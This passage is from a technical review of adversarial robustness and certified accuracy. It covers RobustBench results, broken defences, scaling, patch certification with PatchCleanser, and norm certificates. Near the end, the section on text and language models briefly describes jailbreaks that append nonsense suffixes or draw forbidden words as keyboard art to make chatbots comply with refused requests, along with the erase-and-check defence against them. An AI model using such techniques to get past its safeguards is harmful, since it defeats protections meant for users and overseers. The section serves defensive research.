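However, the line had to slope downward because the six models form a Pareto front, meaning that none of them beats another on both measures. The line describes the best compromises among the 18 models, and a typical model can be far from it. One small MobileNet had 59.1% clean accuracy, close to AlexNet's, but was among the easiest to attack. Within the ResNet, Inception and DenseNet families, the deeper networks were slightly more robust to ℓ∞ changes and generally more accurate.

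Su and colleagues tested each model only on images it classified correctly, so the less accurate models also had an easier set of images. They repeated the test on 327 images that all 18 models classified correctly and found the same trend.

They also tested the adversarial examples made for each model on the other 17. Most of these images fooled only models from the same family, although those made for the VGG networks fooled many others. A model can therefore look much more robust than it is when tested with adversarial examples made for a different model.

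### Robustly trained models

RobustBench lists 98 CIFAR-10 models that their developers meant to be robust, and one ordinary network for comparison. It ranks them by the lowest accuracy that any known evaluation has found at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The leader is a 2024 network from Bartoldson and colleagues, with 93.68% clean and 73.71% attacked accuracy. Clean accuracy varies along the list as follows:

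| Place on the list | Attacked accuracy | Median clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 67.3% to 73.7% | 93.3% |
| 41 to 50 | 57.1% to 57.7% | 86.7% |
| 71 to 80 | 43.9% to 51.6% | 86.5% |
| 89 to 98 | 0% to 36.5% | 90.5% |
| 99 (ordinary training) | 0% | 94.8% |

The most robust models and most of the least robust ones have higher clean accuracy than those in the middle. Every model with more than 92% clean accuracy ranks in the top 18 or the bottom seven for robustness.

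Clean and attacked accuracy are more closely related on ImageNet, at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255. Across the 29 robustly trained models on RobustBench, their rank correlation is 0.91, where 1 would mean the models rank in the same order on both. The leader is a Swin-L, a type of vision transformer, with 78.62% clean and 59.68% attacked accuracy. The ordinary ResNet-50 on the list is an exception, with higher clean accuracy (76.52%) than 19 of the 29 robust models but zero attacked accuracy. A robustly trained ResNet-50 has 64.02% clean and 34.96% attacked accuracy, so robust training lowered this architecture's clean accuracy by 12.5 points.

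Much of the positive correlation probably arises because larger networks and more training images tend to raise both accuracies. For example, one CIFAR-10 network has 85.29% clean accuracy and 57.14% attacked accuracy, while the same architecture from the same paper reaches 91.10% and 65.87% with extra training images. The correlation does not rule out a trade-off when the network and training set are fixed.

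The model with higher clean accuracy can also have lower attacked accuracy. Each pair of numbers below gives clean accuracy first and attacked accuracy second. MixedNUTS combines an accurate ordinary network with a robust one.

| Dataset and radius | Higher clean accuracy | Higher attacked accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | MixedNUTS: 95.19%, 69.71% | WideResNet-94-16: 93.68%, 73.71% |
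| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 from 2021: 95.74%, 82.32% | WideResNet-70-16 from 2023: 95.54%, 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | MixedNUTS: 83.08%, 41.80% | WideResNet-70-16: 75.22%, 42.66% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | MixedNUTS: 81.48%, 58.50% | Leading Swin-L: 78.62%, 59.68% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | Swin-L with different training: 79.36%, 53.82% | Leading Swin-L: 78.62%, 59.68% |

In the clearest case, two CIFAR-10 networks have clean accuracies of 93.69% and 93.68%, a difference of one test image, but their accuracies under attack are 63.89% and 73.71%, a difference of 982 images.

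Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. RobustBench's ImageNet figures come from 5,000 images, and a different sample can shift them by more than the difference between adjacent models on the list. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports 62.3% accuracy under attack for a Swin-L that RobustBench lists at 59.56%. The paper's figure comes from 1,000 images, so its standard error is about 1.5 points.

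### Why equally accurate models can differ so much

Clean accuracy depends only on how a model handles ordinary photographs, which are a tiny part of the space of possible images. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the rest of that space for 18 CIFAR-10 networks. They started from random noise and adjusted it until a network assigned it to a chosen class with more than 90% confidence. They then measured how many directions the resulting images varied in, using the participation ratio:

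(Σλ)² / Σλ²

Each λ is the variance along one direction. If the images vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10.

Real photographs of one class have a ratio of about 10. For an ordinary network with 94.78% clean accuracy, the images it confidently assigned to a class had a ratio of about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072, and looked like noise to people. For the most robust networks, the ratio was about 250. Salvatore and colleagues argue that a set of images that extends in nearly every direction passes close to any given photograph, so a small change to the photograph is enough to move it into the set. Across the 18 networks, those with lower ratios had higher attacked accuracy.

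The correlation does not prove that the high ratio causes the fragility. Part of the robust networks' lower ratio may come from the 90% threshold, which is stricter for them because they typically give only 60% to 70% confidence to photographs they classify correctly.

### Comparing the best attacked and certified accuracies

On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, the best attacked accuracy on RobustBench is 73.71%, while SortNet, the Lipschitz network mentioned earlier, has 40.39% certified accuracy. These figures come from two different models, so the 33-point difference does not measure how much robustness current proofs fail to capture in either one.

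SortNet's true robust accuracy cannot exceed its clean accuracy of 54.84%, so its slack is at most 14.5 points. The RobustBench leader's slack could be anywhere from zero to 73.71 points, because its certified accuracy is unknown and its true robust accuracy could be well below its attacked accuracy. Part of the 33-point difference also comes from training the two networks differently, and a better verifier could not remove that part.

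The same problem arises in the ℓ2 norm. At a radius of 0.5, the highest accuracy under attack that RobustBench lists for CIFAR-10 is 84.97%. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports 56.7% certified accuracy at that radius for its own network, the highest of the seven methods it compares.

That certified figure may be too high. Dhar and colleagues limit the Lipschitz constant of each block of layers to 2 and state that a stack of blocks has the same limit. But Lipschitz constants multiply, so the limit is 4 for two blocks and 1,024 for ten. Unless another part of the design prevents this growth, their certified radii are too large. The next-best method in their comparison has 51.4% certified accuracy.

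One entry on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list reports both attacked and certified accuracy. This small network with certified training has 44.73% clean, 32.64% attacked and 32.24% certified accuracy, so its certified accuracy is at most 0.4 points below its true robust accuracy. It ranks 92nd, above six defended models with clean accuracies between 79% and 94%. No future attack can reverse that order, because the network's certified accuracy is higher than the attacked accuracy of all six. If two models have no certificates, a better attack could change their order.

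### Defences whose scores collapsed

Mangal and colleagues point out that the accuracy measured under attack depends on the attack and on when the evaluation took place. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine uncertified defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. These defences make the gradient useless to an attacker but do not remove the nearby adversarial examples.

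Researchers responded with adaptive attacks, each designed for one defence. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke many defences that their developers had already tested with adaptive attacks. RobustBench therefore accepts outside evaluations and lists the lowest known accuracy next to the AutoAttack score.

In three cases on the RobustBench list for CIFAR-10, developers added a component to an existing robust network. One component is a block meant to damp small changes in the input. The other, MeanSparse, replaces small variations in the network's internal values with their average. The table gives the attacked accuracies:

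| Added component | Original network | With component, AutoAttack | With component, lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable neural ODE block (2021) | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse, first network (2024) | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, second network (2024) | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |

Under AutoAttack alone, each component seemed to add 1.0 to 4.7 points, but under stronger attacks all three modified networks scored lower than the originals. MeanSparse's AutoAttack score of 75.28% would put it first on the list, but its lowest known score puts it second, behind the network it was meant to improve.

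Scores for networks with a defence called k-Winners-Take-All fell further. One network's score dropped from 18.50% to 7.40% on the same list, and an adaptive attack reduced another's to 0.16%.

*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) used stronger tests to show that this defence masks its gradients and is much less robust than its developers had claimed. The defence had seemed unusually trustworthy because its AutoAttack score was high but plausible, and changes optimised against it looked meaningful to people. This is common for robust models and suggested that the gradients were useful.

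*Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) reports that attacks on CLIP models, which learn from pairs of images and captions, are significantly stronger when computed with 32-bit numbers than with 16-bit numbers.

These failures also affect the correlation between clean accuracy and robustness. A failed defence often leaves clean accuracy high. One RobustBench entry, for example, has 93.79% accuracy on clean inputs but 0.26% under attack. If the attacks used for testing are too weak, such a model seems both accurate and robust.

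### Does scale close the gap?

Bartoldson and colleagues studied how attacked accuracy grows with the size of the network and the amount of training data. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 images, and varied the quality of the images. For perfect artificial images, one of their fitted formulas for the loss is

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of images, and the other letters are fitted constants. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but E remains.

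The formula helped them use computation more efficiently. A network with 79 million parameters reached 71.59% attacked accuracy, almost one percentage point more than an earlier network with 267 million parameters and a similar training budget. The network from their largest run still leads RobustBench.

But their formulas also predict that accuracy under attack levels off near 90%. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of 2024's leading processors. That is up to a billion times the computation used for their best network, so the prediction extrapolates far beyond their data. It also assumes the same training method and type of network.

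In the human trial, three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 altered images that the best network got wrong. They judged that 727 of these no longer clearly showed the original class. In 39% of the 727, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. Excluding the 727 images raises the network's accuracy under attack from 73.71% to 79.49%.

The attack lowered this network's accuracy by 20 points, and the 727 images account for at most 7.3 of those points. At least 12.7 points therefore come from images whose correct label was still recognisable. The estimate is rough because only three people rated the images, and all of them worked on the study.

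Larger-scale training has also raised attacked accuracy on ImageNet. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang (2024) reports 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 for a one-billion-parameter model trained on one billion images. That is 11 points above the top RobustBench model, but the model still misclassifies 29% of the images under attack.

### Large pretrained models

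Scale seems to help less when models have no adversarial training. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 pretrained image models, including CLIP, DINOv2 and SigLIP, with training sets from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They measured how often a model misclassified a changed image after classifying the original correctly. This rate fell by about 3.2 percentage points with ten times as much data and by about 13.4 with ten times as many parameters. Their fitted line falls only from about 36% at the smallest dataset to 23% at the largest.

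Models with more training data also tended to be larger, so the effects of data and size are hard to separate. Data quality also seems to matter. The largest DINOv2 model had the lowest rate, 10.3%, even though the SigLIP models were trained on about 155 times as much data.

However, Zimmerli and colleagues used visible changes such as coloured masks, blur and artistic styles, and did not search for the worst change to each image. Their results therefore cannot be compared with accuracies under attack at a fixed radius, and a model with a rate of 10.3% could still have almost no robustness to small adversarial changes.

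*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) reports that Llama 3.2 Vision answered questions about clean images less accurately than LLaVA-1.5-13B but lost less accuracy under PGD. As with the gap between clean and certified accuracy, a smaller loss does not by itself mean that a model is more robust.

High attacked accuracy also does not mean that a model classifies images as people do. Reznik and colleagues took four robust ImageNet models that rank in the same order on clean accuracy (71.0% to 79.7%) and attacked accuracy (42.2% to 62.3%). They generated 1,008 images on which two of the models disagreed, such as an image that one model labels a lion and the other a golden retriever, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels.

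Each model agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on images designed to make it disagree with another model. The average had to be 50%, because exactly one of the two models can match a person's choice. The model with the highest attacked accuracy could still have agreed with people much more often than the others, but it did not. A fairer test used 17 other robust models from RobustBench that had not been used to make the images. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

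## Evidence from outside the certified perturbation set

A certificate covers one perturbation set, such as all ℓ∞ changes up to 2/255. People who rely on a classifier also care about changes outside that set, such as larger changes to a few pixels, fog, stickers on a road sign or reworded text. A small gap between clean and certified accuracy would be more useful if it also predicted resistance to these other changes.

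### Changes measured in another norm

Part of the answer is geometry. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, work out how far a certificate in one norm extends to another. For inputs with d values, an ℓp certificate of radius r covers ℓq changes up to

r · min(1, d^(1/q − 1/p))

An ℓ2 certificate of radius r covers ℓ∞ changes only up to r/√d, where d is the input dimension, which is why smoothing covers so little in the ℓ∞ norm. Likewise, an ℓ∞ certificate at 8/255 covers ℓ2 changes only up to 8/255, or about 0.03, a sixteenth of the usual ℓ2 radius of 0.5.

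Beyond these limits, a model may still be robust, but only measurement can show it. Dhar and colleagues tested their ℓ2-certified network, HyCAS, against ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255 on medical images. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, an attack of this size is about twelve times too large for even an ℓ2 certificate of radius 1 to apply. These are some of the accuracies under AutoAttack:

| Method | ℓ2 certificate? | Chest X-rays | Bowel tissue | Skin lesions | Retinas |
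|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyCAS | Yes | 86.9% | 88.2% | 65.8% | 71.8% |
| CTRW (random filters) | No | 84.5% | 86.7% | 63.3% | 69.7% |
| Adversarial training | No | 74.2% | 76.3% | 54.2% | 58.3% |
| ARS (smoothing) | Yes | 72.8% | 74.6% | 52.7% | 57.6% |
| DRS (smoothing) | Yes | 71.6% | 73.5% | 51.6% | 56.5% |

Methods with ℓ2 certificates came first and last, so having a certificate did not predict the ranking. The standard deviations across five seeds are 2.4 to 4.1 points, so adversarial training's lead over ARS could be chance. The gap of 13 to 14 points between HyCAS and ARS is much too large to be chance.

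HyCAS's lead may come from something other than robustness. It draws fresh random numbers on every run, and Dhar and colleagues note that attacks which average over such randomness have often broken uncertified randomised defences. HyCAS's scores under ℓ∞ attack are also uncertified, so they are reliable only if the attack averaged over the randomness.

The study also cannot show whether networks with a small ℓ2 gap tend to be robust to ℓ∞ perturbations. On skin lesions, HyCAS has 97.2% certified accuracy at radius zero in one test and 74.6% clean accuracy in the other. Certified accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, so the two tests must have used different models or different versions of the task.

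### Brightness, blur and weather

Ordinary changes to a photograph are often far larger than the usual certified radii. Brightening a CIFAR-10 image by a tenth of the full range moves every pixel value by 25.5/255, more than three times the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. The ℓ2 length of the change is about 5.5, eleven times the usual limit of 0.5. A person would still recognize the brighter image easily, but no certificate at these radii covers it.

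Yin and colleagues (2019) found in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* that adversarial training and training on noisy images made models better at handling noise and many kinds of blur, but worse at handling fog and changes in contrast. These models learn to rely less on fine detail, which is mainly what noise and blur affect, whereas fog and contrast changes affect the broad pattern of light and dark.

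*Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions* (2021) tested models with certificates from randomized smoothing and found that they too are vulnerable to corruptions that change the broad pattern of an image, including weather effects. Mangal and colleagues cite studies in which norm-bounded robustness improved resistance to other kinds of change. Both findings can be right because the effect depends on the corruption. The gap between clean and certified accuracy is therefore a poor guide to performance in bad weather.

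Some ordinary changes, such as rotation, can also be certified. A single number, the angle, describes each rotated version of an image, even though these versions do not form a ball in any norm. Mangal and colleagues point to methods that limit such parameters instead of the pixel changes. A verifier can then try to prove that the model's answer stays the same for every angle up to, say, ten degrees.

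### Patches

A patch attack changes only a small area of the image, but by as much as the attacker likes, as a sticker on a road sign would. On a 224 by 224 image, a patch over 2% of the pixels can change about 3,000 values by their full range. The change can have an ℓ2 length of up to 55, far outside the usual norm-bounded sets. Even so, certified accuracies against patches are some of the highest on large images.

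The best-known method is PatchCleanser, which Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal introduced in 2021. It uses a set of masks, each blanking out part of the image, arranged so that at least one covers the whole patch wherever the attacker puts it. To certify a test image, the verifier applies each mask and each pair of masks to the unaltered image and runs the classifier each time. The image has a certificate if every answer is correct. With 36 masks, this takes 666 runs, 36 with a single mask and 630 with a pair.

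When in use, the defence first applies each mask alone. If all the answers agree, it returns that answer. If they disagree, it pairs each mask whose answer differs from the majority with every other mask in turn. It returns a minority answer only if all the pairs for that mask give the same answer, and otherwise returns the majority answer.

Suppose an attacker adds a patch to a certified image. One of the masks hides the patch completely, so the classifier receives the same input as it would from the unaltered image under that mask, and its answer is correct. If all the single-mask answers agree, they therefore agree on the correct label. If a wrong answer is in the minority, the second round pairs its mask with the one that hides the patch. That pair gives the correct label, which eliminates the wrong answer. If the correct answer is in the minority, the mask that hides the patch gives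 the correct label with every second mask, so the defence returns that label.

The proof does not relax the network, so it works for classifiers of any size. On ImageNet, PatchCleanser had 83.9% clean accuracy and 62.1% certified accuracy against a square patch covering 2% of the image, a gap of 21.8 points. By comparison, LipNeXt's certified accuracy on ImageNet in 2026 was 41.2% at the small ℓ2 radius of 36/255.

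These results depend on a classifier that copes well with masked images. *CertMask* (2025), which presents a newer defence of this kind, notes that the PatchCleanser models had extra training with Cutout, which blanks out random squares in the training images. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) shows what can happen without such training. It applied PatchCleanser to German traffic signs with a patch covering 2.4% of the image, before and after training the classifiers on masked signs. The last column is the difference between the two before it:

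| Classifier and training | Certified | Correct under a patch attack | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide CNN, ordinary | 1.7% | 72.8% | 71.1 points |
| Wide CNN, masked signs | 53.5% | 80.9% | 27.4 points |
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 4.8% | 74.6% | 69.8 points |
| ResNet-50, masked signs | 60.0% | 85.7% | 25.7 points |

Training on masked signs raised certified accuracy by more than 50 points and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.6 points for one classifier and 2.4 for the other. With ordinary training, the classifiers did slightly worse under the same attack with the defence than without it, because they misread many masked signs.

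The undecided images may or may not be robust. The attack targeted the classifier without its defence, so a patch designed to defeat the defence would probably succeed more often. The figures come from 2,000 test images, with one training run per setting.

*Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) certifies that the correct label stays among a model's top k answers. Its certified accuracy also fell almost linearly as the patch grew, but it still certified between 29.9% and 57.3% of ImageNet images with a patch 96 pixels wide, which covers 18% of a 224 by 224 image.

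A patch certificate does not cover faint noise across the whole image, because no mask can hide all of the noise. An ordinary classifier defended by PatchCleanser can have high certified accuracy against patches but no robustness to ℓ∞ perturbations of radius 8/255.

### Is norm-bounded robustness worth certifying?

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer and colleagues argued that researchers had rarely tied the usual perturbation sets, which allow only small changes to an input, to a realistic attack. An attacker often has no original image to stay close to and can submit any input that works. Mangal and colleagues summarise this line of criticism as saying that the small-change rule is too weak because real attackers do not respect it, and also too strong because it assumes that they control every pixel.

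Known attacks support the first half of that criticism. NIST (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a study of a commercial system that detects fake login pages from their appearance. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that the system had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using optimisation. In the second half of 2020, ID.me, a service that verifies identities by face recognition, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks. The methods included masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people.

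Mangal and colleagues accept that the sets are narrow but regard robustness within them as a minimum requirement. If an invisible change flips a model's answer, the model must rely on something meaningless to people, and it would be odd to trust it with larger changes. They also argue that nobody can write a general definition of "looks the same to a person" that a verifier could use. A second network could judge similarity, but an attacker could fool both networks at once. A norm is a crude measure of similarity, but it makes a proof possible.

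Their other main argument is that certificates stop the cycle in which defences are proposed and then broken, since no future attack within the set can succeed on a certified input. The collapsed defences on RobustBench show why that guarantee is valuable. They also argue that accuracy and robustness need not conflict when the classes are far enough apart.

Cullen and colleagues do not dispute the proofs, but they object that wrong answers can have certificates too, so one cannot tell from a certificate whether someone has already tampered with the input. An adversarial example can have one if the attacker has pushed the input far enough into the region the model assigns to a wrong class.

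They also worry about the word "guarantee". An operator who believes a model is certifiably robust may see no need for other protection, even though rotations and changes in other norms remain possible. They call the likely result "security theater". They argue that overconfidence could cancel the benefit of partial protection, and that people without expertise will eventually rely on the results, even if only experts use these tools now.

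They support the concern about overconfidence with an analogy to privacy guarantees rather than a test of how people interpret certificates, so the size of the problem is unknown. They also argue that certificates can help attackers, who can use a published radius to rule out inputs and narrow their search for adversarial examples. They therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

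The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Cullen and colleagues accept that the guarantee holds if the attacker stays within the certified radius and norm, and Mangal and colleagues accept that real attackers may not. They still disagree about how often real attackers stay within those limits. The cases that NIST describes suggest that attackers committing image-based fraud often do not.

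### Certificates on live inputs

Without labels for new inputs, an operator can see only the certified rate, which is the share of inputs with a certificate, whether the answer is right or wrong:

certified accuracy = certified rate − share of inputs certified but wrong

If 70% of live inputs get certificates and the model is wrong on 10% of all inputs, its certified accuracy is between 60% and 70%. But the operator does not know the current error rate, and it can rise when the inputs change, such as when a hospital buys a new scanner.

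Certified accuracy measured on a labelled test set carries over to live use if the new inputs come from the same source. Mangal and colleagues prove that it is then a lower limit on average accuracy under any attack within the certified perturbation set, provided that such attacks never change the correct label. By Hoeffding's inequality, sampling error has at most a 5% chance of making the measured figure more than 1.2 points too high with 10,000 test images, or more than 5.5 points too high with 500.

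An operator can also check each input as it arrives and reject any without a certificate at radius ε. Mangal and colleagues prove that an attacker limited to ε cannot change the model's answer on an input that passes this check. The original input lies within ε of the accepted one, so it is inside the certified region and gets the same answer.

An adversarial example can have a valid certificate if the certificate's radius is smaller than the distance the attacker can move an input. For example, a model might take a single number and answer "cat" below 0 and "dog" above it. An attacker who can move inputs by up to 0.5 moves a cat from −0.2 to 0.3. The model then answers "dog", with a valid certificate of radius 0.3. An operator who accepts any certificate will accept this wrong answer, while one who requires a radius of 0.5 will reject it.

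The check protects the answer, but an attacker can still cause rejections. For example, a cat at −0.6 has a certificate of radius 0.5. If an attacker moves it by 0.2 to −0.4, the answer is still "cat", but the input no longer has that certificate and is rejected. An input needs a certified radius of at least 2ε at the start to guarantee that it keeps both its answer and a certificate of radius ε under attack.

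With the smoothed ImageNet model from Hedayatnia and colleagues, 74% of the images keep their correct answers against an attacker limited to an ℓ2 length of 0.5, but only the 64% with a certified radius of 1 are sure to pass a check at 0.5 as well, apart from sampling error. For an operator who rejects uncertified inputs, the relevant figure is therefore the certified accuracy at twice the attacker's radius.

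Live checks also have to be fast. Mangal and colleagues consider smoothing and linear relaxation too slow for this and prefer Lipschitz networks, which need only one run. Cullen and colleagues reply that smoothing is easy to spread across many processors. Live checks are also harder for patches, because PatchCleanser certifies the unaltered image and the image that arrives may already contain a patch. *MRCert* (2026) is an attempt to certify such images after deployment.

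### Text and language models

Text has no natural equivalent of a faint change to every pixel. NIST says attacks on text are harder to define because words are discrete and an altered sentence has to keep its meaning. Adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a film review, while a complete rewrite can preserve it. A limit on the number of edits can therefore allow changes that alter the correct label and exclude many that do not.

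One solution is to list acceptable replacements for each word. A 100-word review with five synonyms for each word has 6¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10⁷⁸. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia and colleagues (2019) covered all such combinations during training by passing interval bounds through the network. On film reviews, their model had 75% accuracy under attack, compared with 8% for an ordinary model. The value of the guarantee depends on the quality of the list, since a word that works as a synonym in one sentence may be wrong in another.

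A certificate can also cover a limited number of insertions, deletions and replacements. *RS-Del* (Huang et al., 2023) adapts randomized smoothing by deleting random parts of the input instead of adding noise. It reports 91% certified accuracy for a malware detector when up to 128 bytes are edited. Program files are often thousands of times longer than that, and adding a large block of harmless code is outside the certified set.

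For chatbots, certification has worked best on the narrower task of detecting harmful requests. Some attacks add a string of apparent nonsense to a request that the model would otherwise refuse. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) describes a method called erase-and-check. To guard against added endings of up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), the method removes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to 20, and runs a safety filter on the full prompt and each shortened version. If the filter flags any of them, the system rejects the prompt.

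One of these versions is the original request without the added ending, so the attack must fail if the filter recognises that request as harmful. The certified detection rate for harmful requests is therefore at least the filter's ordinary detection rate, and there is no gap compared with the filter alone.

The system rejects more harmless requests, because each one now has 21 chances to trigger a false alarm. If each check had an independent 1% false-alarm rate, the system would reject 19% of harmless requests. The true figure would probably be lower, because checks on overlapping text are not independent. Insertions in the middle of a prompt are harder to cover, because the number of versions to check grows very quickly.

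These methods don't extend to everything a language model does. Certified accuracy requires one correct answer and a set of inputs that share it, but an open question can have many good answers. NIST describes an attack that gets a chatbot to comply with a prompt it would otherwise refuse by drawing the forbidden word as a picture made of keyboard characters. The two prompts mean the same thing, but they differ by more edits than any reasonable limit would allow. An AI agent may also read web pages or files that an attacker has written from scratch, in which case there is no original text to compare them with.

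### What official guidance asks for

In its 2025 guidance, NIST names three defences that have proved resilient: adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification. It says the first two reduce accuracy and the third requires heavy computation. It also describes the trade-off between robustness and accuracy as inherent, a view that Mangal and colleagues reject. NIST recommends testing new defences against strong attacks designed for each one, but its chapter on these attacks sets no radius or minimum certified accuracy.

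Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2026) released the next edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning* as a draft on 9 November, with comments due by 18 December. It classifies attacks and defences and is meant to give later standards and practice guides a common vocabulary. According to NIST (2026), it focuses on attacks on agentic systems, meaning AI that acts on a user's behalf. Such systems often lack the fixed labels and small perturbation sets that certified accuracy relies on.

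NIST has also moved towards a security model based on constant monitoring and updates. To support this model, it announced a mathematical proof in June that extends the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI (NIST, 2026). This model is compatible with certification. A valid certificate for a fixed network and a fixed perturbation set never expires, but each update to the network's weights requires new certificates.

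The EU's AI Act is similarly general. Article 15 requires measures against adversarial examples, where appropriate, for systems the Act classifies as high-risk, but it does not specify a norm, a radius or a certified accuracy. The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) is closer to certification because it sets out how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. A developer who follows it still has to decide which input changes matter for the application.
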